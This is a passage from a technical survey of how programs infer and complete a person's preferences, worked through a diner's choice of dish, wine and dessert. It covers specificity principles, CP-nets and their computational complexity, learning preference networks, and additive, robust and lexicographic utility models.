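Fish now ranks above meat in all four matching pairs. The result is also unique, because if two orderings fit the statements, giving each menu the better of its two numbers preserves both ceteris paribus and optimistic comparisons.

Some mixtures don't determine a single ranking. Suppose the diner's only statement is "fish over meat" on the pessimistic reading, so that some meat menu has to be worse than every fish menu. A program that ranks menus as high as possible would put seven at the top and one meat menu below them, but the principle doesn't determine which of the four meat menus that should be.

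*Reasoning With Various Kinds of Preferences* (Kaci and van der Torre, 2008) identifies which kinds of statement give a unique ordering. It distinguishes sixteen kinds, from strict to loose and from careful to opportunistic, and shows that each principle works with eight. It also gives efficient algorithms for finding the orderings. In general, optimistic kinds suit the minimal specificity principle and pessimistic kinds suit the maximal one. But the two sets of eight overlap, so some kinds suit both principles and others suit neither. The strong and ceteris paribus readings suit both because they specify exactly which menus must beat which. The opportunistic reading suits neither because it requires only that some fish menu beat some meat menu, so a program could satisfy it by lowering any one meat menu or raising any one fish menu.

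Neither principle alone is therefore enough for a diner who makes both optimistic and pessimistic statements. Kaci and van der Torre also consider merging an ordering built from the top with one built from the bottom. A simple way to merge two orderings is to rank one menu at least as high as another only if both orderings do. This rule settles 25 of the 28 pairs in the two ceteris paribus orderings above. The merged relation is incomplete because the two orderings disagree on how meat-white-cake ranks against fish-white-ice cream, fish-red-ice cream and meat-red-cake, which leaves those three pairs incomparable.

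### What she rejects and what she wants

So far, the program has had to choose whether a lack of information counts for or against a menu. Benferhat and colleagues avoid this choice by separating negative preferences, which describe what a person rejects, from positive ones, which describe what she wants. A menu can be neither rejected nor wanted because, as *Bipolar possibility theory in preference modeling* (2006) notes, people don't necessarily desire what they tolerate.

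The program gives each menu two numbers, one for how acceptable it is to the diner and one for how much she desires it. It calculates acceptability using minimal specificity, so every menu starts at 1 and drops only if it has a feature she rejects. If she rejects a feature with weight w, every menu with that feature is acceptable to degree 1 − w at most. The program calculates desire using maximal specificity, so every menu starts at 0 and rises only if it has a feature she wishes for. A wish with weight w means that every menu with that feature is desired to degree w at least.

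Suppose the diner rejects red wine with weight 0.8, and wishes for fish with white wine with weight 0.7.

| Menus | Acceptable | Desired |
|---|---|---|
| Fish with white wine | 1 | 0.7 |
| Meat with white wine | 1 | 0 |
| Either dish with red wine | 0.2 | 0 |

Meat with white wine is fully acceptable to her, but she has shown no desire for it. A single ordering built on one principle would lose part of this. Meat with white wine could tie with fish with white wine if saying nothing about an outcome counted only in its favour, or with the red wine she rejects if it counted only against.

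Each new rejection can only shrink the set of acceptable menus, while each new wish can only enlarge the set of desired ones. Benferhat and colleagues treat both effects as applications of a single rule of minimal commitment: "do not represent more information than you have."

The two numbers must also be consistent, meaning that no menu can be more desired than it is acceptable. If she adds a wish for cake with weight 0.5, fish-red-cake would be desired to degree 0.5 but acceptable only to degree 0.2. The program could ask whether she wants cake even with red wine, or only in menus she would accept.

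This approach gives a reason for choosing each principle, but applying it requires knowing which kind of statement the diner is making. "I prefer fish to meat" could mean that she would be unhappy with meat, or that she would be especially pleased with fish. A program could ask whether she would mind having meat. It would also need a rule to combine the two numbers into a single ordering, such as ranking menus by acceptability first and using desire to break ties.

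### When narrower statements override broader ones

The other meaning of specificity matters in recent database research, where programs have to match a shopper's general preferences to particular products. *Preference Queries over Taxonomic Domains* (Ciaccia, Martinenghi and Torlone, 2025) gives the example of a shopper who prefers white wine to red but prefers Amarone, a red, to white. A taxonomy that lists each wine under its colour lets the program recognise that the two statements conflict.

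The shop has six bottles: two of Arneis, which is white, two of Amarone, one of Barolo and one of Canaiolo. If both statements count equally, each Arneis is at least as good as each Amarone and each Amarone is at least as good as each Arneis, so the shopper seems indifferent between them. The program returns every bottle that no other bottle strictly beats, which is all but the Barolo. Under the specificity rule, the program rewrites the broader statement as "white over red, except Amarone". It then returns only the two Amarones and the Canaiolo, which neither statement ranks in this example.

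The rule can conflict with transitivity. In another of their examples, someone prefers autumn dates to September dates but, as an exception, prefers 10 September to 10 October. The program removes the opposite ranking of those two days from the general preference. But 30 September is both an autumn date and a September date, so the general preference still ranks 10 October above 30 September, and 30 September above 10 September. By transitivity, 10 October is at least as good as 10 September, which again contradicts the exception.

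Ciaccia and colleagues prove that no method can always achieve both transitivity and freedom from such conflicts. They define one operation that removes conflicts and another that adds the comparisons required by transitivity, and show that their order affects the result. Any sequence of these operations, however long, is equivalent to one of eight. Only two of the eight guarantee transitivity while minimizing the remaining conflicts. One adds the required comparisons, removes conflicts, then adds the required comparisons again. The other removes conflicts first, then follows the same three steps. These two sequences can select very different products, although one typically resolves more conflicts in common practical cases.

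The algorithms that rank outcomes as high or as low as possible avoid this trade-off, because a complete ordering is transitive by definition, but they may find no ordering. On the optimistic reading, the shopper's two statements about wine contradict each other, because some white would have to rank above every red, including every Amarone, while some Amarone ranked above every white. The pessimistic reading gives the ordering she probably has in mind, with Amarone first, Arneis second and Barolo last. It puts the Canaiolo at the bottom with the Barolo, because nothing she said requires it to rank higher. The database method put the Canaiolo among the best bottles, because nothing she said ranked another bottle above it.

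## Conditional preference networks and the comparisons they leave open

A conditional preference network, or CP-net, stores ceteris paribus statements compactly and ranks one menu above another only if that follows from the statements. It leaves other comparisons open, whereas the methods that rank every menu as high or as low as possible fill all the gaps in what the diner said. Craig Boutilier, Ronen Brafman, Holger Hoos and David Poole proposed CP-nets in 1999, in *Reasoning with Conditional Ceteris Paribus Preference Statements*, and set out the full theory with Carmel Domshlak in *CP-nets* in 2004.

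### The graph and its tables

To build a CP-net, a program asks the diner, for each attribute, which other attributes can change her preference over its values. These are the attribute's parents, and an arrow runs from each parent to the attribute. She then ranks the attribute's values for every combination of its parents' values. Suppose she gives these answers:

| Attribute | Parent | Preference |
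|---|---|---|
| Dish | None | Fish over meat |
| Wine | Dish | White over red with fish, red over white with meat |
| Dessert | None | Cake over ice cream |

The graph has one arrow, from dish to wine, showing that her taste in wine depends on the dish. The arrow describes her preferences, not a causal relation. By contrast, *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) starts from a causal graph and derives which independencies a person's preferences should have.

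Each preference in the table compares menus that differ in one attribute. Changing that attribute to the preferred value is called an improving flip, and one menu beats another if a chain of improving flips leads from the second to the first. Boutilier and colleagues prove that if the arrows form no loops, these chains give exactly the comparisons that hold in every ranking consistent with the tables.

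Leave dessert aside and start with meat and white wine. The first flip changes the wine to red, because she prefers red with meat. The second changes the dish to fish, and the third changes the wine back to white. The chain passes through all four combinations, so it ranks them completely:

fish-white ≻ fish-red ≻ meat-red ≻ meat-white

With dessert included, one menu beats another only if its dish and wine rank at least as high in this chain and its dessert is at least as good. This rule decides 22 of the 28 pairs of menus. In each of the other six, one menu has the better combination of dish and wine but comes with ice cream, while the other has the worse combination but comes with cake, as with fish-white-ice cream and meat-white-cake. Fourteen strict rankings of the eight menus are consistent with these preferences.

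### A priority nobody stated

A diner who prefers white wine with everything leaves 48 rankings open. This diner leaves only 14, although she hasn't said which attribute matters more. The difference comes from the middle of the chain, where the CP-net ranks fish with red wine above meat with red wine. The fish meal has the right dish but the wrong wine, and the meat meal has the reverse, so the dish takes priority over the wine. Boutilier and colleagues call this priority "somewhat surprising", and it holds for every parent and child in a CP-net.

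The priority comes from the ceteris paribus reading, under which "fish over meat" compares fish and meat with the same colour of wine. Red suits meat but not fish, so keeping the colour the same changes how well the wine goes with the food. By preferring fish unconditionally, the diner has accepted it even with the wrong wine, perhaps without noticing.

Choosing different attributes would remove the priority. Suppose the program records whether the wine suits the dish, instead of the wine's colour. "Fish over meat" then ranks fish-white above meat-red, and fish-red above meat-white. The order of fish-red and meat-red is left open, and 48 rankings fit again. The diner could have described her tastes in the same words both times, yet recording the colour rules out 34 of those 48 rankings.

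A parent variable's priority grows with the number of its children. If her preferred dessert also depended on the dish, fish with the wrong wine and dessert would have to rank above meat with the right ones.

It also makes one ordinary set of tastes impossible to record this way. Suppose a diner likes fish and meat equally but wants the wine to suit the dish. Fish-white beats fish-red, which ties with meat-red, which beats meat-white, which ties with fish-white, so fish-white would have to beat itself. Boutilier and colleagues warn against combining indifference about a parent with a preference that depends on it, using an example of the same form. They suggest merging the two attributes into one with four values, or allowing arrows in both directions.

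### Easy and hard questions

The program finds the best menu in time proportional to the number of attributes. It takes the attributes in an order that puts parents before children, and assigns each one the best value given its parents' values. Here that produces fish, then white wine, then cake. If the kitchen has no fish, the program sets the dish to meat and continues as before, which gives red wine and cake.

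Some applications need only the best outcome, not a full ranking. Boutilier and colleagues describe a system for displaying medical records in which a physician writes a CP-net for the layout. For example, the physician can hide the CT scan by default and make the X-ray's display depend on whether the scan is visible. When a reader opens part of the scan, the system keeps that choice fixed and recalculates the best display for everything else.

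If only the complete menu fish-white-cake is unavailable, the next best is either fish-red-cake or fish-white-ice cream, and the CP-net doesn't rank those two. Fish-red-cake comes second in nine of the 14 rankings, but choosing it for that reason would assume that all 14 are equally likely.

A program can also easily find a ranking that fits a CP-net without loops. It picks an attribute with no parents, puts the outcomes with that attribute's best value first, and repeats the process within each group. If it starts with the dish, then takes wine and dessert, all the fish menus come first. If it starts with dessert, all the cake menus come first. Both rankings fit everything the diner said, but they disagree on all six open pairs.

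A shop can use a related method to sort its products so that no product appears below one it definitely beats. For m products with n attributes, the sorting time grows in proportion to nm². The guarantee requires complete tables. Boutilier and colleagues suspect that if customers leave some entries blank, even deciding whether one product could go above another becomes hard.

The hard question is whether one outcome definitely beats another, which researchers call dominance. The program has to find a chain of improving flips, and the order of the flips matters. To show that fish-red beats meat-white, it might start with meat-white and change the dish first. That leads to fish-white, the best combination, which no flip can improve. If it changes the wine first, it reaches meat-red, and changing the dish then leads to fish-red.

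When every attribute has two values and at most one parent, the program can avoid such dead ends by working from the bottom of the graph upwards. Boutilier and colleagues' method takes time proportional to n² at most. *Probabilistic Conditional Preference Networks* (2013) reduces this to time proportional to n, even though the shortest chain can itself have about n² flips. More complicated graphs are harder:

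| Question | Graph (two values per attribute) | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Does any ranking fit? | No loops | Always yes |
| Does any ranking fit? | Loops allowed | PSPACE-complete |
| Does A beat B? | At most one parent each, no loops | Proportional to n |
| Does A beat B? | No loops even ignoring the arrows' direction, limited number of parents | Polynomial |
| Does A beat B? | At most one directed path between any two attributes | NP-complete |
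| Does A beat B? | Loops allowed | PSPACE-complete |

No known method solves NP-complete problems in polynomial time, and PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard. *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* shows that dominance is NP-hard even when no attribute has more than three parents. For graphs without loops but with many paths between attributes, it was unknown in 2018 whether dominance belongs to NP. One obstacle is that the shortest chain of flips can be exponentially long, so it can't serve as a short proof.

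The PSPACE results come from Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014). *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* relates these networks to automated planning, the task of finding a series of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Each table entry works like an action with a precondition, such as "if the dish is meat, change the wine from white to red".

Detecting an open pair can be as difficult as confirming a comparison. In *A Knowledge Compilation Map for Conditional Preference Statements-based Languages*, Fargier and Mengin (2021) prove that deciding whether two outcomes are incomparable is NP-hard, even without loops. A program can therefore sort a catalogue quickly without being able to tell which comparisons follow from the customer's statements and which it added. This is a worst-case result, and Boutilier and colleagues give several techniques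 that often shorten the search. With only three attributes, a program can check every chain.

### Asking for stronger statements

One way to settle the open pairs is to let the diner say more. TCP-nets, which Brafman and Domshlak introduced in 2002, add statements about which features matter more. These statements can be conditional, as when a traveller says that a better seat matters more than a better airline on a night flight.

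Suppose the diner says that the wine matters more than the dessert. For either dish, she then prefers the right wine with ice cream to the wrong wine with cake. That ranks fish-white-ice cream above fish-red-cake, and meat-red-ice cream above meat-white-cake. By transitivity, these two comparisons settle three more of the six open pairs. Only the comparison between fish-red-ice cream and meat-red-cake remains open, so two full rankings are still possible.

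The diner supplied this information herself, but the program may apply it more broadly than she intended. If the restaurant had ten wines and ten desserts, "wine matters more" would mean that the slightest improvement in the wine outweighs the greatest improvement in the dessert, though she may have been thinking only of a good wine and a bad one.

Nic Wilson's conditional preference theories allow more precise statements. As Fargier and Mengin explain, each statement can list attributes that are free to differ, while any attribute it doesn't mention stays the same. In their example, someone planning a holiday would rather leave now than next month, whatever the destination and means of transport. TCP-nets translate efficiently into statements of this kind.

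If the diner prefers fish to meat whatever the dessert, as long as the wine is the same, then the worst fish menu (fish, red wine, ice cream) beats the best meat menu (meat, red wine, cake). Every fish menu therefore beats every meat menu, and four rankings remain. The same four remain if she prefers fish "whatever the wine and dessert", because the CP-net had already given the dish priority over the wine. Asking her to choose between the worst fish menu and the best meat menu could settle just as much, without requiring her to think about importance.

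Free attributes also save space. With ten other yes-or-no attributes, one "whatever the rest" statement can replace 3¹⁰ = 59,049 statements that hold unmentioned attributes fixed.

Fargier and Mengin study a still more general language that also allows comparisons between combinations of values. The holidaymaker can say that, if leaving now, flying to the second-choice city is better than driving to the favourite one. A CP-net would leave that comparison open. This language can represent any preference relation, but testing dominance in it is PSPACE-complete.

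### Putting weights on broken preferences

Instead of asking more questions, a program can give each preference a weight and rank the menus by the total weight of the preferences each menu breaks. The table shows the totals for two sets of weights. The first gives 4 to the dish, 2 to the wine and 1 to the dessert. The second gives them 2, 1 and 4 respectively.

| Menu | Preferences it breaks | Total with 4, 2, 1 | Total with 2, 1, 4 |
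|---|---|---|---|
| Fish-white-cake | None | 0 | 0 |
| Fish-white-ice cream | Dessert | 1 | 4 |
| Fish-red-cake | Wine | 2 | 1 |
| Fish-red-ice cream | Wine, dessert | 3 | 5 |
| Meat-red-cake | Dish | 4 | 2 |
| Meat-red-ice cream | Dish, dessert | 5 | 6 |
| Meat-white-cake | Dish, wine | 6 | 3 |
| Meat-white-ice cream | All three | 7 | 7 |

Both sets of weights preserve the 22 comparisons that follow from her statements, but they rank the other six pairs in opposite orders. The dish only has to weigh more than the wine to preserve those 22 comparisons, and her statements don't limit the weight of the dessert.

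Weights make comparisons faster because a program can compare two totals directly instead of searching for a chain of flips. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) approximates CP-nets with soft constraints, which penalize an outcome for breaking them rather than ruling it out. But the weights also determine how much of one attribute makes up for a loss in another. If a programmer chooses them, the resulting comparisons are the programmer's. Boutilier and colleagues suggest that users might easily provide a small amount of numerical information, in which case the weights would at least reflect something the person said.

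Weights can also apply to rules that allow exceptions. In *A framework for Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming* (2025), each rule describes what is typical in some situation and carries a whole-number weight. A program uses the weighted rules to rank the possible solutions to a problem. A preference therefore doesn't have to hold in every case, but someone still has to choose the weights.

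### Weights without numbers

Dubois, Prade and Touazi (2013), in *Conditional Preference Nets and Possibilistic Logic*, tried to reproduce CP-nets without numbers. They gave each attribute a symbolic weight and assumed only that a parent weighs more than its children. Comparing menus only by the heaviest preference each one breaks would leave all four meat menus tied, which is the drowning problem again.

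Two finer methods compare menus A and B by the preferences each one breaks. The first pairs each preference that A breaks with a different one that B breaks. A ranks higher if B's preference is at least as heavy in every pair, and either B's is heavier in at least one pair or B breaks more preferences overall. The second, a version of the discrimin ordering, ignores the preferences that both menus break. A ranks higher if B breaks all the heaviest of the remaining preferences.

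Dubois and colleagues prove that the first method never orders a pair that the CP-net leaves open, although it can miss some of the CP-net's comparisons. The second method keeps all of the CP-net's comparisons but can add more. These results contradicted earlier claims that such methods reproduce CP-nets exactly. The first method is exact if no attribute has more than one child, as in the diner's CP-net. In her case, the second method also gives the same 22 comparisons.

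When the chain of dependence is longer, the second method can rank outcomes that the CP-net leaves unranked. Suppose the diner wants cake with white wine and ice cream with red. Fish-red-cake has the wrong wine for the dish and the wrong dessert for the wine, while only the dish is wrong in meat-red-ice cream. The CP-net leaves this pair open, but the second method ranks the fish meal higher because the dish has the most weight. This ranking relies on the assumption that one preference high in the graph outweighs any number of preferences below it.

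Dubois and colleagues argue that such gaps are a fault of the CP-net. In an example with five attributes, violating the preferences for two children is better than violating the preference for their parent. Yet violating the preferences for one child and one grandchild cannot be compared with either, which they call "troublesome". This looks odd if the arrows represent levels of importance. But the diner gave the program those arrows to show which preferences depend on which, and rankings that satisfy all her statements can order the disputed pairs either way.

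### Preferences that don't fit

A CP-net cannot express a general rule with exceptions. A diner who prefers fish to meat, except with red wine, has to make wine a parent of the dish and state a preference for each colour of wine. This works if she knows all the exceptions in advance, but each yes-or-no condition she adds doubles the size of the dish's preference table.

Exceptions can also create loops. Goldsmith and colleagues describe a diner who prefers meat if the wine is red and fish if it is white, and who also prefers red wine when eating meat and white when eating fish. Each attribute is therefore a parent of the other. The preferences are still consistent. The diner prefers either matched meal to either mismatched one, but hasn't compared the two matched meals with each other, or the two mismatched ones. No CP-net without loops produces the same ordering.

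Other loops do produce contradictions. If she wanted the wine to suit the dish but the dish to clash with the wine, she could make improving flips until she returned to the combination she started with.

Boutilier and colleagues accept that some preferences need networks with loops but doubt that such preferences matter much in practice. They found it hard to invent reasonable examples of them in several domains, and report that networks without loops worked well for arranging web pages and medical records. However, their evidence comes from people designing documents, and a preference for matching food and wine is ordinary. Merging dish and wine into one attribute solves the problem for this diner, but leaves a longer list of values to rank.

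Of the 24 strict rankings of the four dish and wine combinations, 16 fit some CP-net without loops. Goldsmith and colleagues note that as the number of yes-or-no attributes grows, the number of rankings that fit becomes exponentially smaller than the total.

Fitting a ranking is also easier than fully specifying it. Suppose a diner's ranking is fish-white, fish-red, meat-white, meat-red. She prefers fish to meat and white wine to red, and the dish matters more to her than the wine. A CP-net can record both preferences but, as Fargier and Mengin show, can't place fish-red above meat-white without an importance statement or something similar. Another diner's ranking is fish-white, meat-red, fish-red, meat-white. She cares most that the wine suits the dish, and after that she prefers fish. Specifying her ranking requires a statement that compares dish and wine together, unless the program records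 whether the wine suits the dish.

A related complaint is that CP-nets don't deal with trade-offs, which are often the reason people want advice. Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge that ceteris paribus statements are weak here. Leaving a trade-off open is reasonable when the program can ask about it or needs only the best outcome. The unstated priority of parents over children is harder to defend, because it settles a trade-off without the person's knowledge. A program could check this priority by asking the diner whether she would choose fish with red wine over meat with red wine.

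### Learning a network from choices or text

Filling in tables takes effort, and *Learning tree-structured CP-nets with local search* cites psychologists' doubts about asking for preferences directly. The alternative is to infer the tables from choices. But if a diner picks fish with white wine over meat with red, her reason may be the dish, the wine or the combination. Even a choice between two menus that differ only in the wine doesn't show which other attributes her preference depends on.

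*Ceteris Paribus Preference Elicitation with Predictive Guarantees* proves that learning a CP-net from pairwise comparisons is intractable, even under several simplifying assumptions. It also gives an algorithm that finds a suitable network if the comparisons meet certain conditions. The local-search method is limited to trees, in which each attribute has at most one parent, and improves a candidate network step by step.

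Learning is much easier if the program can ask questions. It can change one attribute at a time to see whether the person's preference reverses, and it can propose a whole network for her to correct. The number of questions then grows with the size of her network, but only logarithmically with the total number of attributes, so irrelevant attributes add few questions. Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018), in *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, calculated theoretical measures of how hard such networks are to learn, which show how close existing algorithms come to the best possible.

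More recently, Gimenez and Mengin (2024), in *Learning Conditional Preference Networks*, learn from sales data by looking for the network that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data. A good network shortens the description of the sales record because it predicts many of a product's features from a few others. They prove that finding the best network is NP-complete, and they test their algorithm on a car maker's real sales history.

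Gimenez and Mengin consider online configurators, in which a buyer picks some features of a product, such as a car, and the program suggests the rest. CP-nets suit this task because they make it easy to compute the best completion of a partly specified car, which is all the task requires. But a sales history combines many buyers' choices and doesn't show which cars they rejected, so the suggested features may reflect what other customers usually bought.

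Text is another possible source. Kang, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *LLM-augmented Preference Learning from Natural Language*, tested how well large language models classify the preferences in comparative sentences, and described this as a first step. Such a classifier can detect that someone prefers one thing to another, but a CP-net also needs the conditions under which the preference holds. People may not mention those conditions, so a program that builds a CP-net from their writing may still have to ask them about some of the arrows.

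## Completion by assuming a simple model of the person

A CP-net leaves many pairs of menus unranked because it adds few assumptions to what the diner said. A program can rank more of them by assuming that her whole ordering has some simple form and keeping only the orderings of that form that fit her answers.

*Computation and Complexity of Preference Inference Based on Hierarchical Models* (Wilson, George and O'Sullivan, 2024) covers both approaches with one definition. The program starts with a set of candidate orderings and infers a preference if it holds in every candidate that fits the person's answers. If every complete ordering is a candidate, the program infers only what follows by transitivity, as it does with a CP-net. If all the candidates have one simple form, fewer of them fit the answers, so they have more preferences in common and the program infers more. The extra inferences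 can help a recommender decide what to show next, but they may be wrong if the person's ordering doesn't have the assumed form.

### Adding up points

The usual assumption is additive utility. Each value of each attribute is worth a fixed number of points, and an option's utility is the total:

u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ)

Here xᵢ is the option's value on attribute i. Leaving dessert aside, let fish be worth f points more than meat and white wine w points more than red. If meat with red wine scores 0, meat-white scores w, fish-red scores f and fish-white scores f + w. "Fish over meat" means that f is positive, and "white over red" means that w is positive. That puts fish-white first and meat-red last. If the diner adds that she prefers fish-red to meat-white, then f is larger than w and the ordering is complete:

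fish-white ≻ fish-red ≻ meat-white ≻ meat-red

With only two attributes, those three answers would also complete the ordering on the ceteris paribus reading. Once dessert is included again, additivity rules out more rankings. Preferences for fish, white wine and cake, other things being equal, leave 48 possible rankings of the eight menus, but adding up points can produce only 12 of them. If she also prefers fish-red-cake to meat-white-cake, 24 of the 48 remain, but only 6 of the 12. Under additivity, cake adds the same amount to both menus, so her preference must also hold when the dessert is ice cream.

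This cancellation is an independence assumption. Brafman and Domshlak (2009), in *Representing, Eliciting, and Reasoning with Preferences*, call one group of attributes preferentially independent of another if the person's preference over the first doesn't depend on the second. An additive function requires every group of attributes to be preferentially independent of the rest. In each of the 36 rankings that additivity rules out, a trade-off between two attributes reverses when the third changes. For example, the diner might give up white wine to get fish if there's cake, but not if there's ice cream.

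An additive model assumes that the value of each feature doesn't depend on the others. A diner who wants white wine with fish and red with meat violates this assumption. Brafman and Domshlak point out that, under additivity, someone who likes sugar in coffee must also like it in tea. The amount each feature adds is also fixed, so if a sunroof adds $1,000 to the value of a new Porsche, it must add $1,000 to the value of any other car.

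Generalised additive utility relaxes this by scoring small groups of attributes together, and the groups may overlap. For a holiday, one table could score location and season, and another season and facilities. The diner whose wine depends on her dish needs four numbers for dish and wine together and two for dessert. Ten yes-or-no attributes scored in nine overlapping pairs need 36 numbers, compared with 1,024 if every full combination is scored separately. But someone has to choose the groups, and few people could say how many points "beach in winter" deserves. Brafman and Domshlak warn that such functions "are not for lay users".

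### Working backwards from a ranking

People also find it hard to state points for single attributes. In 1982, Eric Jacquet-Lagrèze and Yannis Siskos presented a method that doesn't ask for them, called UTA, from the French for "additive utilities". The person ranks a few complete options, and the program looks for an additive function that reproduces the ranking. *Preference Disaggregation Analysis with Criteria Selection in a Regularization Framework* (2025) gives the standard formulation. Each attribute's points must never fall as the attribute improves, and the program scales the totals. For a numerical attribute such as price, the program finds the points at a few marked values and draws straight lines between them.

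A diner compares menus that differ only in dish and price. A menu's score is the sum of its points for each. Fish gets f points and meat gets none. A price of £40 gets no points, £30 gets a, £20 gets b, and £25 gets the average of a and b. The best menu, fish at £20, scores 1, so f + b = 1. The diner ranks three menus she knows, from best to worst, as meat at £20, fish at £40 and meat at £30, so b > f > a.

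Sometimes no additive function fits the ranking, so the program gives each ranked option two error terms, one for scoring it too high and one for scoring it too low. Linear programming can then quickly find the function with the smallest total error. If that total is zero, the function reproduces the ranking exactly.

The additive model is still standard. The 2025 paper combines UTA with regularisation, a penalty for complexity, to select which attributes the function uses. *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information* (2026) proves that a program can recover two people's functions at once from anonymous answers to a finite number of questions. For each question, people give the value that would make two options equally good. Their answers have to be exact, though, and the studies of preference reversal found that matching tasks like these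 can give different results from choices.

### Picking one function

Many functions usually fit a ranking of a few options. In the example with prices, f = 0.4 and b = 0.6 fit the diner's ranking with either a = 0.1 or a = 0.3. If a = 0.1, meat at £20 beats fish at £30 by 0.6 to 0.5, but if a = 0.3, fish at £30 wins by 0.7 to 0.6. Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions*, give a similar example and object that such a prediction may reflect only an arbitrary choice of function.

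One way to make the choice less arbitrary is to pick the scores with the widest margin, meaning that the smallest gap between a preferred option and its alternative is as large as possible. *Preference learning and multiple criteria decision aiding* (Hüllermeier and Słowiński, 2024) explains how this turns ranking into classification, the task of sorting examples into two classes. If the diner prefers fish-red-cake to meat-white-cake, the program subtracts the second menu's features from the first's. The result, "plus fish, minus white wine", is an example of a good exchange, and its opposite is an example of a bad one. A support vector machine, a standard classification method, then finds the scores that separate good exchanges from bad ones by the widest margin. The same method can use less deliberate evidence, such as a click on one search result but not on its neighbours.

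Another way is to average all the functions that fit the stated preferences, treating all fitting scores with the same total as equally likely. The table applies both methods to a diner who prefers fish, white wine and cake, other things being equal, and who also prefers a meal of fish, red wine and cake to one of meat, white wine and cake.

| Method | Fish | White wine | Cake | Fish-red-cake or fish-white-ice cream? |
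|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widest margin | 2 | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Average | 3 | 1 | 2 | Fish-red-cake |

The average makes cake worth more than white wine, although she has never compared them. Her last answer ruled out functions in which white wine is worth more than fish, which lowered white wine's average. Nothing she said limits the value of cake. A related method, which Gilbert and colleagues trace to Charnetski and Soland in 1978, ranks one option above another if more of the functions that fit her answers favour it. Cake is worth more than white wine in two-thirds of them, so that method also puts fish-red-cake first.

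These are defensible ways to guess, but the result depends on technical choices the diner never sees. Scaling the scores differently could change the average. If the program stops early, the order in which she answered questions also matters, since an attribute may score higher only because she hasn't been asked about it.

### Preferences that hold under every fitting function

Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński proposed in 2008 to use all the fitting functions instead of picking one. Their method, robust ordinal regression, responds to what *Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps* (2015) calls the main drawback of UTA, that the person's answers don't determine a unique function. *Robust Ordinal Regression in case of Imprecise Evaluations* (2012) defines the method's two relations:

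- Option x is necessarily preferred to y if x scores at least as high as y under every fitting function.
- Option x is possibly preferred to y if x scores at least as high as y under at least one fitting function.

The program can test for a necessary preference without listing the functions. It uses linear programming to find the fitting function least favourable to x. If x still scores at least as high as y, the preference is necessary. To test for a possible preference, it finds the function most favourable to x and makes the same comparison.

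For the diner in the table, 22 of the 28 pairs of menus have a necessary preference. In the other six, such as fish-red-cake and fish-white-ice cream, each menu is possibly preferred to the other, so the program would leave the pair unranked. Minimax regret uses the same set of fitting functions to recommend an option, whereas necessary preference gives a partial ordering.

A partial ordering can be hard to explain to someone who wants to see scores. *Supporting the robust ordinal regression approach to multiple criteria decision aiding* (2021) describes a way to find the smallest set of functions that reproduces both the necessary preferences and the open pairs. Two functions are enough for this diner. One gives 4 points to fish, 2 to white wine and 1 to cake, and the other gives them 2, 1 and 4. Every comparison that holds under both functions is necessary, and the functions disagree on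 all six open pairs. Showing her the two rankings side by side would make clear that the open question is how much she cares about dessert.

The method must also handle imperfect answers. *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) starts from a function that fits the person's answers as closely as possible, then tests which preferences hold under all the functions close to it.

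A preference labeled "necessary" is guaranteed to hold only if the person's utility is additive. Suppose a diner who likes white wine with fish and red with meat has answered only one question, preferring meat-red to meat-white. Every additive function consistent with that answer also ranks fish-red above fish-white. The program would therefore label this second preference necessary, even though she prefers white wine with fish. Considering every function of one form avoids an arbitrary choice of scores, but the results can still be wrong if her utility doesn't have that form.

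### One attribute at a time

In a lexicographic model, the person compares options on the most important attribute first and looks at the next one only if the options tie, just as the second letter matters in alphabetical order only if the first letters are the same. If the diner prefers fish, white wine and cake, only six rankings of the eight menus fit this model, one for each order of importance of the three attributes.

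Such a model needs few answers even with many attributes. With ten yes-or-no attributes, ten questions reveal the preferred value of each, and at most 22 more put the attributes in order of importance. At most 32 answers therefore rank all 1,024 outcomes, which would take about 8,770 comparisons without the model. An additive model generally needs more than 32 answers, because the program must also learn when several minor advantages outweigh a major one.

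Lexicographic models don't need those questions because they rule out such trade-offs. If the dish matters most and the diner prefers fish, the diner must prefer fish with the worst wine and dessert to meat with the best. People sometimes decide this way, as when they eliminate options one feature at a time, but many would make an exception if they liked the fish only slightly more and the rest of the meal was awful.

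A program can still be careful within this assumption by inferring only what holds in every lexicographic ordering that fits. *Efficient Inference and Computation of Optimal Alternatives for Preference Languages* illustrates this with flights that differ in airline (KLM or LAN), time (day or night) and class (economy or business). A traveller gives two answers:

- KLM by day in economy is better than KLM by night in business.
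- KLM by night in business is at least as good as LAN by day in economy.

The first answer shows that if time matters most, the traveller prefers day flights, and if class matters most, the traveller prefers economy. But in the second answer the traveller didn't choose the LAN flight, which was by day and in economy. The airline must therefore matter most, with KLM preferred. The program can infer that the traveller prefers every KLM flight to every LAN flight, and prefers LAN by day in economy to LAN by night in business.

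An additive model supports only the second of these conclusions. If KLM is worth 1 point, a day flight 10 and business class 9, the scores fit both answers, but KLM by night in economy scores 1 and LAN by day in business scores 19. The two answers are the same in each case, so the different conclusions come from the assumption about trade-offs.

The program can quickly test whether the answers fit some lexicographic model. It starts with an empty order of importance and adds one attribute at a time, choosing any attribute and ranking of its values that doesn't yet contradict an answer. For many common kinds of statement, it never has to undo a choice. When it can add nothing more, it checks the result against all the answers. To find out whether a preference follows from the answers, it adds the opposite preference to them and tests whether they still fit some lexicographic model.

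The hierarchical models that Wilson and colleagues study are less strict. Several criteria can be equally important, in which case the program adds up their scores before comparing options. In the researchers' own example, three options have these penalties, where lower is better:

| Option | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 0 |

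Suppose someone strictly prefers A to B. If criteria count one at a time, criterion 1 has to come first, because B does better on the other two. The ordering is then A, C, B. If criteria can share a level, 1 and 3 might be equally important. A and C would then each have a combined penalty of 1, and they also tie on criterion 2. The program can still infer that C beats B, but it can no longer infer that A beats C, only that A is at least as good.

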